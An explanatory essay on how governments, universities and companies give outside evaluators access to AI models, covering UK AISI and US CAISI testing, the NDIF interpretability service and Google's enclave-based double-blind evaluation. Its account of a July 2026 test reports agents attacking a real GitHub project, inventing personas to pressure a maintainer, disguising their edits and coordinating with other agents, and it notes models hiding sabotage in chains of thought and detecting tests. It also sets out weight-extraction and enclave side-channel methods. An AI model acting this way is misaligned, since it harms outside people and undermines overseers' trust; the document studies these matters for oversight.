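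The American institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. In May 2026 it signed others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The new agreements cover testing before and after release, and developers may supply versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

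AISI has received much more access than a customer would. Anthropic gave it a snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 before the model's release. In April 2026, AISI compared what Claude Mythos Preview told users with its chain of thought, and found that the model often tried to disguise sabotage. AISI can also switch off some developers' classifiers, the filters that block dangerous behaviour, and it has tested the monitors that companies use internally.

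None of this requires access to model internals. A chain of thought is text that the model writes, and switching off a filter doesn't reveal weights or activations. Nearly all of it would fit in AL1, the lowest of the three access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed.

The institute has the skills to do more. It has a research programme on using models' internals to control them, and in October 2026 it published a study of whether a safeguard in open-weight protein models survives fine-tuning. It has had less access to closed models, although it took part in a trial of a secure enclave in 2024.

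In its public account of its most closely documented test, in July 2026, AISI does not say who held the weights. They most likely stayed on computers that the developer controlled. The AI agents ran on virtual machines in AISI's own research environment, but an agent's software can send requests to a model running elsewhere. When the test went wrong, AISI "disabled internal access to the most capable models", which sounds more like cutting a connection than deleting files. AISI also does not say what security clearance the testers needed, a surprising omission for a body whose staff handle some of the most dangerous models in existence.

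### The change in Washington

Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. MeriTalk reported that the American institute, CAISI, also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Its testing concentrates on national security risks, particularly cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

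On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gives other agencies a large part in this work. It gave them 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the assessments to build on CAISI's existing work.

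Developers of covered models may then give the government early access for up to 30 days. According to NTD's *Trump Signs AI 'Cyber Defense' Executive Order* (2026), this period comes before full public release, but according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026), it comes before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners". The difference matters for models like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected companies in April 2026 and did not offer to the public. If the period comes only before a public release, a developer could share such a model widely without the period ever starting. A&O Shearman's version therefore makes more sense for an order about cyberattacks.

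Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, so a developer that offered the full period would just meet the minimum of 20 that Charnock and colleagues set for AL1. The order makes access subject to conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. It also lets developers work with the government to choose which trusted partners get early access.

Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, calls the order voluntary in form but points to the institutional structures it creates. The government also had other means of persuasion. In June it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which forced the company to suspend access to them (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). It lifted the controls by the end of the month. A company that has just been through this is likely to think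 hard before declining a voluntary review. The episode also shows that AISI is vulnerable, since a British institute that tests American models needs the US government's tolerance as well as the developer's consent.

### The July 2026 test

AISI set out to compare two cyber ranges, simulated networks on which an AI agent practises breaking into computers. It ran seven models 122 times in total, including 43 runs of Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts to selected partners, and 35 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent had to find a protected piece of data inside the network.

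According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran the agents and set the test conditions. It deliberately left internet access on so that the agents could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which it could do as a "trusted testing partner". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes the missing safeguards and the internet access as intentional.

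On July 28, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. A Mythos 5 agent had given up on the simulated network and was attacking a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It had submitted a malicious change to the project, and it invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly questioned the change, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also tried to get real people, or their AI coding tools, to run files it sent them. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

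The maintainer refused the code. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun on July 25. The institute eventually counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI found that the actions caused no real-world harm, though it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

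Flaws in the test partly explain the attacks. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended limits. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the internet access and disabled classifiers. These flaws are not a full explanation, because some agents attacked outsiders even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

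### Two investigations of one model

AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations on October 23, after discussing their findings with each other. They had agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts while a larger group saw redacted ones.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study for AISI, examined whether the model had honestly mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. When an agent's history grows too long for the model to process during a task, software replaces it with a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue, with another program imitating the internet,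 or asked it directly about the target.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. They concluded that the model was probably engaging in "motivated reasoning", using bad arguments that let it continue its task. One such argument was that a project containing instructions for an AI coding tool must have an AI maintainer, even though many human programmers use such tools.

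Other models had the same fault to a lesser degree. In 100 new simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Claude models suspected much more often that they were being tested for alignment (whether they behave as intended), so AISI could not tell whether they were better behaved or better at recognising tests.

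Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covered the same runs. When the company restarted the main run from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models, according to Kumari. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reported Anthropic's conclusion that the model had shown severe overreach and dishonesty. The company's first statement in August, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), was milder and called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate AI agents safely.

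Anthropic also said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express. That may be true, but Järviniemi and colleagues cite the company's analysis of a different incident, in which one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct because the model's faulty reasoning made it look acceptable. Outsiders would need to test the monitors on the July transcripts to judge how reliable that claim is.

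The lack of access to model internals also limited the investigation. AISI relied heavily on the models' chains of thought and their answers to questions, and Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no clear way to verify either, since both came from the models under investigation. Activations, which Anthropic had used in September to reassess its own four incidents, could have provided a partial check. AISI also suspected that Anthropic's training had favoured finishing tasks over caution, but it lacked the training information needed to check this.

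### When one body owns the model and another runs it

Before the attack, each side relied on a protection that the other controlled, and both protections failed. Anthropic had agreed to let AISI switch off the classifiers, so it depended on AISI to contain the model. AISI had been unsure whether a model with alignment training needed to be told to leave outsiders alone, so it depended partly on Anthropic's training.

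Although the work was divided in this case, AISI could both remove the classifiers and open the internet connection, so its misjudgment alone was enough to remove both barriers between the model and the public. A developer could instead agree to remove the classifiers only in an environment that blocks all but approved sites, and ask a third party to confirm the settings before the run. However, a developer with a say over test conditions could use it to obstruct an unwelcome test. A fixed rule for all evaluators would be harder to abuse than case-by-case approval.

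Private arrangements have failed in a similar way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which an outside partner had built the tests and a misconfiguration connected them to the internet, although the instructions told Claude that it had no internet access. One incident dated from January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, after its first search had missed the relevant transcripts. AISI detected its own problem in three days and published an account a week later. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, since Tor traffic is unusually easy to notice, but it doesn't support the idea that a government laboratory is an especially careless host.

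The Record noted that the incidents raised questions about liability. AISI's report does not say who would have compensated the project's users if the maintainer had accepted the code. Anthropic could have blamed AISI's open internet connection, and AISI could have blamed the behaviour of Anthropic's model. An access agreement should settle who is liable, who must monitor the runs and who must warn the people affected before testing begins. AISI gave the warnings itself in July, when it notified GitHub and contacted others the agent had targeted. It also worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind.

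### What a state evaluator adds

The strongest argument for a state evaluator is that it may have information about threats that no company or charity can get. In 2024, AISI argued that state-backed evaluators are uniquely able to use this information in tests of national security risks. A biologist outside government can judge whether a model's advice is correct, but an intelligence agency may know which step a particular group has failed to master. It is hard to verify how often agencies have such knowledge, since the most useful examples would be secret.

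Because AISI is publicly funded, it doesn't need a developer's fees to survive, unlike Accenture's Faculty, whose work Anthropic is paying for. It still needs the developer's consent to get the next model, so it has some of the same reasons as METR to soften its criticism. There is little sign that it did so in its October report, which gave a damning account of Mythos 5. A government can also work with competing companies at once, which some of them were reluctant to let embedded evaluators do. This let AISI test models from OpenAI and Anthropic on the same 100 scenarios and show that the problem was wider than one company.

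The same concentration makes AISI a tempting target, because an intruder who got into its systems might find ways to query several companies' strongest models with the filters off. In April 2026 the institute put an AI agent in a sandbox on its research platform to see what the agent could learn. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research, but it did not break out of the sandbox. If the developers keep the weights, a breach of AISI would be less serious than the LLaMA leak, because the developers could cut off access.

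Secrecy about government testing puts everyone else at a disadvantage. According to Raconteur, AISI had tested 22 models without naming them at a time when it had published only two detailed evaluations. It has since become more open, publishing named results for several leading models. The American order moves toward more secrecy. If the benchmark is classified, outside researchers can't check whether the NSA has set the threshold sensibly, and a company may struggle to contest a decision that its model is covered.

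Governments also change their minds about what evaluators should do. According to Politico's reporting, as recounted by King & Spalding, a draft of the June order allowed for a 90-day review, and the administration withdrew the draft after David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, urged the president to reconsider. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, wants the NSA to lead the national security evaluations. There is a reasonable case for this, because the agency knows far more about cyberattacks than a standards body does, but it also has an interest in exploiting the weaknesses that models find. Researchers who want to study deception or sycophancy would gain little from either institute's access if officials decide that only weapons and hacking matter.

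In AISI's tests, the developer probably keeps the weights, while AISI hosts the test environment, runs its own tools, vets its staff and checks what leaves the environment, under terms it negotiates with the developer. No outside body has standing oversight, although AISI invited METR to review the July test. CAISI appears to divide the tasks similarly, with the NSA deciding which models fall under the June order.

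## A university-run service for studying open-weight models

A university researcher can study deception or sycophancy in an open-weight model without an invitation from a company or a government. The obstacle is usually hardware. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model with 530 billion weights, which fills about a terabyte of memory on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. Their solution, the US National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), keeps large open-weight models running on a shared academic computer and lets researchers send experiments to them.

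To show the need for the service, they reviewed 184 papers on the internals of open-weight models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores 25%. In 2019–2020, the median publicly released model was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large. Cost probably explains only part of this gap, because small models are also easier to understand.

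### Who runs it and who may use it

In May 2024 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University in Boston for NDIF. The grant runs until April 2028, and the government had committed about $6.2 million by August 2025, according to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*. A team under the computer scientist David Bau writes the server software and NNsight, a free program researchers install on their own computers. The models run on Delta, a group of machines at the University of Illinois' National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA). Northeastern therefore already builds the tools while NCSA hosts the models. They divided the work this way to share equipment and expertise, since they had no secret to protect.

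Access is free, but NDIF's *The Fabric* limits it to educational and research users who have a US affiliation or collaborator and sign in through CILogin, a login service for academics. Anyone in the world can run NNsight on their own hardware.

NDIF's *Get Started* lists several sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* features the largest Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, alongside OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the much older GPT-J and an image generator. The newest of these models came out in August 2025, so they are far behind the models that worry evaluators today. NDIF also offers to load models on request, including versions saved during training, which should help researchers who need newer ones.

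### One experiment, step by step

Activation patching is a common way to find out which activations carry a piece of information. The researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another and checks whether the answer changes. An example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues uses the smallest Llama 3.1 model, which has 8 billion weights, and two unfinished sentences, "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and "The Louvre is located in the city of". Without patching, the model completes the Louvre sentence with "Paris".

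NNsight starts by downloading an outline of the model from Hugging Face. The outline gives the shape of every component but contains no weights, so it fits easily on a laptop. The researcher then writes a few lines of Python that take the output of the model's sixth layer at the last token of "Colosseum", write it over the same layer's output at the last token of "Louvre", and save the final scores. NNsight records these instructions, without running them yet, as an "intervention graph", a description of which values to read, what to do with them, and where to put the results. It can also check on the laptop that the shapes match, which catches many mistakes before they waste computing time on the host.

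Setting "remote=True" makes NNsight send the graph to NDIF as text. NDIF queues the request and passes it to a machine that already has the model in memory. If the model is too large for one GPU, every GPU gets the whole graph but holds only a slice of the weights. The model processes both sentences normally up to the sixth layer, where the host does the copying, and then continues from the altered numbers. It now ends the Louvre sentence with "Rome". This suggests that the model had computed a good deal about the Colosseum by its sixth layer.

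NDIF sends back only the values that the researcher marked for saving. In this example, those are the scores for every possible next token at every position in both sentences. Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 possible tokens, so the result contains over two million numbers. The researcher needs only the top-scoring token at the end of the Louvre sentence, and could have asked NDIF to return just that. NDIF has no reason to require the smaller result, but a host with a secret model would.

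### Many users, one copy

Loading a large model takes much longer than running it once, and NDIF saves time mainly by loading the model in advance. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on the OPT models, an older open-weight family from Meta, with a batch of 32 prompts. They ran it first on a computing node reserved for the researcher and then through NDIF.

| Model | Reserved node: setup | Reserved node: patching | NDIF: setup | NDIF: patching |
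|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 125 million weights | 0.6 s | 0.02 s | 0.1 s | 0.5 s |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 3.5 s | 0.3 s | 0.3 s | 0.6 s |
| OPT, 66 billion | 23.7 s | 1.9 s | 0.4 s | 2.7 s |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 43.6 s | 2.0 s | 0.7 s | 2.4 s |

The paper says that NDIF improves running times for models of 3 billion weights or more, but this is true only if setup time is included. The patching itself was slower through NDIF at every model size. Someone with a big enough machine could load the 70-billion-weight Llama once and, after roughly 110 rounds of patching, would have spent less time in total than with NDIF. The stronger case for the service is that most researchers don't have such a machine.

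Running experiments on the server that hosts the model also avoids sending activations back and forth. The team compared NDIF with Petals, a system in which volunteers' computers each run part of a model and send the activations back to the researcher if they need to be changed. The two took about as long to run an unmodified model, but NDIF was much faster at patching because it made the changes on the server and returned only a summary measure.

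Researchers who share the service have to wait longer for results when it is busy. In a load test, the team simulated between 1 and 100 simultaneous users of the 8-billion-weight Llama on a single GPU, each requesting the output of a random layer. The median response time grew roughly in line with the number of users, and response times became less predictable. At the time, NDIF queued requests and ran each one separately, but it planned to combine several users' requests in one run later.

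Users can safely take turns on one copy of a model only if none of them can leave it altered for the next. Each user's changes last for a single run, and anyone who works with the weights gets a copy of them, so the shared original stays intact. The intervention graph also helps by restricting users to a known set of operations. By contrast, Garçon, a tool Anthropic built for its own researchers, lets them run any code on a model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider that unsafe on a shared model, and each Garçon user needs a separate copy.

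NDIF lets each model's maker decide who may study it. Some makers approve downloads from Hugging Face individually, and a user who can't download the model's outline can't use NNsight to send an experiment. This check is weak, since a colleague could probably share the outline, but that matters little when the weights are already public.

### If the weights were secret

Several of NDIF's conveniences would be dangerous with a closed model. Most obviously, NDIF advertises access to a model's parameters, which include its weights. Working on a copy protects the original from damage but doesn't keep its weights secret, so a host with a closed model would have to block direct requests for them.

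Blocking them would not be enough, because recorded activations can also reveal weights, and a researcher who can write activations as well as read them can extract the weights even more easily. If the researcher inputs a list of numbers that are all 0 except for a single 1 to a block of weights, the output is one column of the block. Repeating this for each position yields the whole block exactly. NNsight's current documentation shows how to run one component of a model on a value taken from somewhere else, which is most of what this method requires. Gradients reveal weights in a similar way. In the earlier toy model, the gradient of the "yes" score with respect to the activation is 3, which is the weight itself.

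Limits on file size would not reliably catch this. A block of 8,000 by 8,000 weights takes up 128 megabytes at two bytes per weight, less than the 160 megabytes of activations in the earlier harmless example. The host would have to forbid certain combinations, such as writing the input to a block and reading its output in the same experiment. It could also return only summaries, such as a probe's scores. Even then, a user could hide weights in the last digits of a permitted result, so the host would also need to limit how much data leaves in total.

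A host can at least inspect an intervention graph before running it, since the graph specifies which values the experiment reads, changes and returns. Free-form code is much harder to judge. NNsight has moved some way towards free-form code, and its current documentation encourages users to write "ordinary Python". Since January 2026, NDIF's technical manual has included a section on a whitelist of Python modules for remote experiments. Such a list suits a service where the main concern is one user disrupting another. A host with secret weights would also have to check what the permitted code computes.

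The outline on the researcher's laptop is also a problem because it reveals the model's architecture, which Anthropic withholds even from METR's embedded evaluators. Developers could instead supply a mock model with different dimensions, but some experiments would then fail on the real model.

Running a closed model on NCSA's machines would also make NCSA a second custodian of it. A company would be reluctant to trust a computer that many universities share, and I think that reluctance would be justified. It would be simpler for the company to run NDIF's software itself, which it can do because the code is public. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider this technically feasible and encourage companies to do it. Researchers would gain standard tools from an outside body, but the company would still hold and host the model and could refuse any experiment it disliked.

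NDIF has not offered a closed model. Its 2024 paper lists GPT-4 and Claude as inaccessible, and the models on its website are all open-weight. A private arrangement elsewhere for similar access to a closed model is harder to rule out, and Goodfire's undefined "deep access" to OpenAI's models might be one. Garçon shows that a closed developer can give its own staff this kind of remote access, so the remaining difficulty is more about trusting outsiders than about engineering.

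### A mediator between researchers and companies

Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, proposed that when companies run the service, someone else should decide which researchers get access. Their report, supported by the Mozilla Foundation, drew on interviews with researchers and on the public terms of six developers: OpenAI, Google, Cohere, Anthropic, Midjourney and Inflection.

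They found that the developers acted as gatekeepers and could favour research that suited their own priorities or threatened their business less. Some offered cheaper access to researchers, but they could also suspend the accounts of people who tested their models for flaws, and few had an adequate appeals process. Most did not make clear when a model or its filters had changed, which makes experiments hard to repeat.

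Seven of the report's eight recommendations ask companies to improve what they already do, for instance by running structured access programmes that give enough access for serious research. The eighth asks policymakers to create an independently mediated programme. Harrington and Vermeulen expected their more ambitious proposals to need government intervention, which is sensible because a company has little reason to give up choosing its own critics. They also argued against leaving outside research to any single body, such as an AI safety institute, because that body would become a bottleneck and lack some of the necessary expertise.

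A mediator would address the bias in selection but not the leaks. It could decide fairly that a sociologist's project deserves access to activations, yet not know whether the resulting file contains the weights. It would need its own technical staff or a separate body to check outputs.

### After the provider says yes

After a provider approves a researcher's access, the researcher may still have to wait for permission from their own university. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, calls this the "authorization gap". Lavinda reviewed the public pages, as of September 19, 2026, of 15 programmes that offer academics AI tools or computing power. Ten met the study's criteria, which included open applications and public terms. AI companies ran six of the ten, universities or consortia ran three, and a public agency ran one. These programmes provided credits, user accounts and computing time,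 but none was for studying model internals.

Lavinda wrote a codebook with ten questions, such as who is liable for the use of an award and how long the award lasts. The questions were then answered for each programme in two AI-assisted passes over saved copies of its pages, each done without access to the other's answers. Where the answers differed, the study reports both.

| Finding | First pass | Second pass |
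|---|---|---|
| States who is eligible | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Does not state how long access lasts | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Reports no measure of use or results | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Does not state who is liable | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| No clear path from award to use without further action by the institution | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Lavinda had expected the programmes to have many hidden institutional requirements. Both passes found only three across all ten programmes, so the study does not support that hypothesis, as Lavinda acknowledges. The problem was that the terms explained how to apply but often left out what happens afterwards.

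The last row of the table is the most striking but the least reliable. The passes gave the same answer for only five programmes, and their agreement beyond chance was 0.275 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The row also combines confirmed obstacles with possible and unclear ones. The detailed results contain one confirmed obstacle, in Anthropic's team plan for scientists, and only the first pass reported it. The figures are therefore better evidence that the terms are vague than that they block researchers.

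The second half of the study covers a single case, with Lavinda as the researcher. A provider had awarded a workspace with 25 accounts for a scientific team. The university, which the study does not name, required staff to contact its IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. Lavinda asked whether a supervised team could use the workspace with public or unrestricted research data. The request produced an automatic ticket, but no substantive reply came in the next 18 days. The university had still not replied when the study appeared.

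Eighteen days is not long for a university, and one case can't show how often this happens. But a policy like this one would also apply to a free NDIF account, and closed models would add confidentiality terms and liability questions for a university's lawyers to review. Researchers who use confidential government data already face approval delays. Programmes should adopt Lavinda's main suggestion and report how many awards lead to actual use and how long that takes, which would take little effort. Universities should publish who decides and how soon researchers can expect an answer.

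The weights of the models on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) are public, so it hardly matters who holds them. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications hosts the models, and Northeastern University builds the tools. Researchers need only a login and, for some models, the maker's permission. NDIF describes no output checking, and the National Science Foundation oversees it only as a funder.

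## Google DeepMind's evaluation inside a sealed computer

NDIF's models are public, but the developer of a closed model wants to keep its weights secret, and an outside evaluator often wants to keep the test secret. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced an attempt to protect both. It let other organisations test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on their private prompts inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator should not be able to read.

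*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents this as the first such test of a proprietary, "frontier class" model. "Frontier class" is generous, since Flash-Lite was the cheapest model in its family and had been on general sale for more than a year, but the weights and the prompts were both real secrets.

### Two sets of secrets

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) defines the underlying difficulty precisely. A privacy problem exists when one side needs something from the other that the other wants to keep private. The problem is mutual when this is true of both sides.

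Evaluators mainly want to hide their test questions. A developer that sees the questions can train on them, by accident or on purpose, which makes the model's score much less meaningful. Tests of dangerous abilities may also contain harmful information. The usual protection is a contract and a promise not to log the prompts. Some evaluators don't consider that enough, which is why the organisers of the ARC-AGI reasoning test didn't run their fully private questions on OpenAI's o3 model.

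An evaluator could avoid the problem by running the model on its own computers, but it would need the weights. In *Double Blind Evals*, the technical report on the Google evaluation, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights to protect a benchmark. The developer also has a reason to read the evaluator's program, because a program it hasn't read might copy the weights and send them out.

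### From the chip's keys to the answers

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, ran the first evaluation. It used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the benchmark has 12,000 public and 12,000 private prompts per language. AVERI's prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed, and they covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own prompts on content harmful in Singapore's context. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, supplied PySyft, the program the parties used to submit and approve code.

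The protection starts in the factory, where the chip maker burns secret numbers into each processor. The processor uses these numbers to derive a private key for signing messages and a public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. The maker publishes a certificate for each public key, so outsiders can tell a genuine chip from an imitation.

Each time an enclave starts, the processor also creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. When the enclave stops, the processor destroys the key. A cloud employee who copied the memory would get only scrambled data. Google's machine used Intel's version of this technology, TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine. The model ran on a single Nvidia H100 GPU. Nvidia's confidential mode extends the protection to the GPU and encrypts the link between the GPU and the processor, as *Benchmarking Confidential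 Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains.

Encryption would not protect AVERI's prompts if the software inside the enclave sent them to Google. The enclave therefore measures its software as it loads. A measurement is a hash, a short code that changes if even one character of the software does. Each layer measures the next before handing over control, so the measurements cover everything from the firmware to PySyft.

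AVERI might learn the hash of the program running in the enclave and still have no idea what the program does. Reproducible builds solve this. If programmers publish their source code and a fixed procedure for turning it into a working program, anyone can repeat the procedure and should get an identical file with the same hash. A single honest person who gets a different hash can expose a substitution. Intel keeps its chips' lowest-level code secret, so everyone has to trust the company for that part.

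During attestation, the processor signs a report of the measurements, and each party checks the signature and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. Each party also supplies a fresh random number that must appear in the report, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. The report includes a temporary public key made by the enclave, which lets each party confirm that its encrypted connection ends inside that enclave. Each party sends its secrets only after completing these checks.

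These measures protect one customer from a cloud provider, but a double-blind evaluation also has to protect two customers of the same enclave from each other. Trask and colleagues start from a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. Both can safely enter their balances if they can read the short program that compares them and attestation shows that the enclave is running that program.

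Google and AVERI could not read all of each other's code, because the code that runs Gemini would reveal its architecture and an evaluator may want to hide its methods of analysis. But even the most secret model consists largely of publicly known operations, such as multiplying grids of numbers, so the two sides can agree on a list of permitted operations. A tool called syft-restrict lets each side black out passages of its code and checks that they use only operations on the list, which excludes anything that could send data over a network. The evaluator can't tell what a hidden passage computes, but knows that it can't send the prompts anywhere.

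Once both parties have approved the code, the enclave runs it and releases the result to the party they chose beforehand. In the MLCommons evaluation, AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and had its own staff grade them. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI then gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a score. The enclave can prevent the developer from intercepting an answer, but it doesn't give the evaluator a right to publish it.

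Whoever launches the enclave has no special power over it except to switch it off. That power is of little use to a developer that wants to suppress bad results, because it can't read the answers and so can't tell when a run is going badly. The right to reject code before the run is much stronger. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, noted that in OpenMined's deployments up to then, model owners could approve or deny every research question. They suggested that legislation could require companies to accept important research they would rather decline.

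Mutual secrecy also prevents the developer from noticing misuse. AVERI's prompts touched on weapons, and a dishonest evaluator with similar access could collect working instructions. This is a good argument for having a separate body do the vetting, since it could read the prompts in advance without showing them to the developer.

### Where AVERI still had to trust Google

The pilot did not fully follow this design, as Trask and colleagues acknowledge. Rewriting Gemini's software to use only operations from open-source libraries would have taken too much engineering, so some of Google's proprietary code stayed in the enclave, where no one could inspect it or restrict it to the agreed list. Google told AVERI about this exception, and AVERI accepted it.

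Another weakness was that nobody outside Google can exactly reproduce the enclave's operating system, Google's Confidential Space. Google publishes the source code and the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process, but each build uses Google's private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

Google therefore owned the model, provided the cloud hosting and verified the attestation. The main argument for enclaves is that a cloud provider can't cheat unless the chip maker colludes with it. That argument is much weaker when the provider also verifies the attestation, and weaker still when the provider is the party that should not see the prompts. Google would have had to subvert its own security systems to see them. That is much better protection than a promise not to look, but it is weaker than Isaac and colleagues' claim that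 "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

The evaluation was an easier test of weight protection because the weights never left Google's cloud. A developer would take a larger risk by sending its weights to an enclave in someone else's building.

Some of the participants also had ties to one another. Half of the technical report's 30 authors are affiliated with Google, including Andrew Trask, who is also affiliated with OpenMined. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* credits a multi-year commitment from the funder Coefficient Giving and lists Google among PySyft's early backers. Brundage said that AVERI took no compensation for the work. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts credits for using their models, including from Google DeepMind. An outside check of the enclave would be more convincing than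 another assurance from the participants, though none of this suggests that anyone rigged the evaluation.

An earlier trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AISI divided the roles better. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the enclave the three organisations set up in 2024 on Microsoft's Azure cloud, using an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100. Microsoft and Nvidia checked the attestation, so neither the developer nor the evaluator controlled the machine or the verification.

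But that trial involved no real secrets. GPT-2, a small public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset called CAMEL-bio stood in for AISI's confidential questions. The organisers left the model's architecture visible, and Anthropic could read AISI's evaluation code, according to Beers and Toner. The obvious next step is a trial that has an independent host, as in 2024, and uses real secrets, as in 2026.

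The procedure should also establish which model the evaluator is testing. Attestation covers the software but not the weights, which the developer supplies afterwards as private data. Trask and colleagues describe no step in the 2026 procedure that links those weights to the model Google's customers use. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a developer may be tempted to submit a safer version for evaluation than the one it sells. The evaluation enclave could sign a hash of the weights, which would reveal nothing useful about them, and the developer could serve its customers from enclaves that attest to the same hash.

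### Attacks on enclaves

Researchers published several attacks on enclaves in 2025 and 2026, and one applies closely to the Google pilot. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh et al., 2026) showed that a malicious cloud operator can infer a user's prompts from an Intel TDX machine without decrypting anything.

The attack exploits a step before the model runs. A program on the main processor splits the prompt into tokens and looks up each token's number in a table. The table is in encrypted memory, but the enclave shares caches and other hardware with the host, so the host can work out which memory locations the enclave is using. Each token has its own place in the table, so the sequence of locations reveals the text. The GPU's protections don't help, because the prompt has not reached the GPU yet.

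The attack worked on all three Intel server processors the team tested. Several members of the team work at Google, and they notified the company, along with Intel and other vendors, in November 2025, nine months before Google announced its pilot. There is no sign that Google used the attack on AVERI or Singapore's institute. Google may also have protected the lookup step, since Hornetz and colleagues built a table that is used in the same pattern for every prompt, with an acceptable slowdown. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) likewise advises that software inside the enclave can prevent such attacks. But Trask and colleagues do not discuss the problem, and future evaluators should ask about it before they upload anything.

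Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) attacked attestation itself in *TEE.fail*. Using second-hand parts and simple soldering irons, they spent less than $1,000 to build a device that sits between a processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. Intel's memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data written to the same memory location always encrypts to the same value. The team used this to build a dictionary of encrypted values, matched the recorded traffic against it, and recovered an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine.

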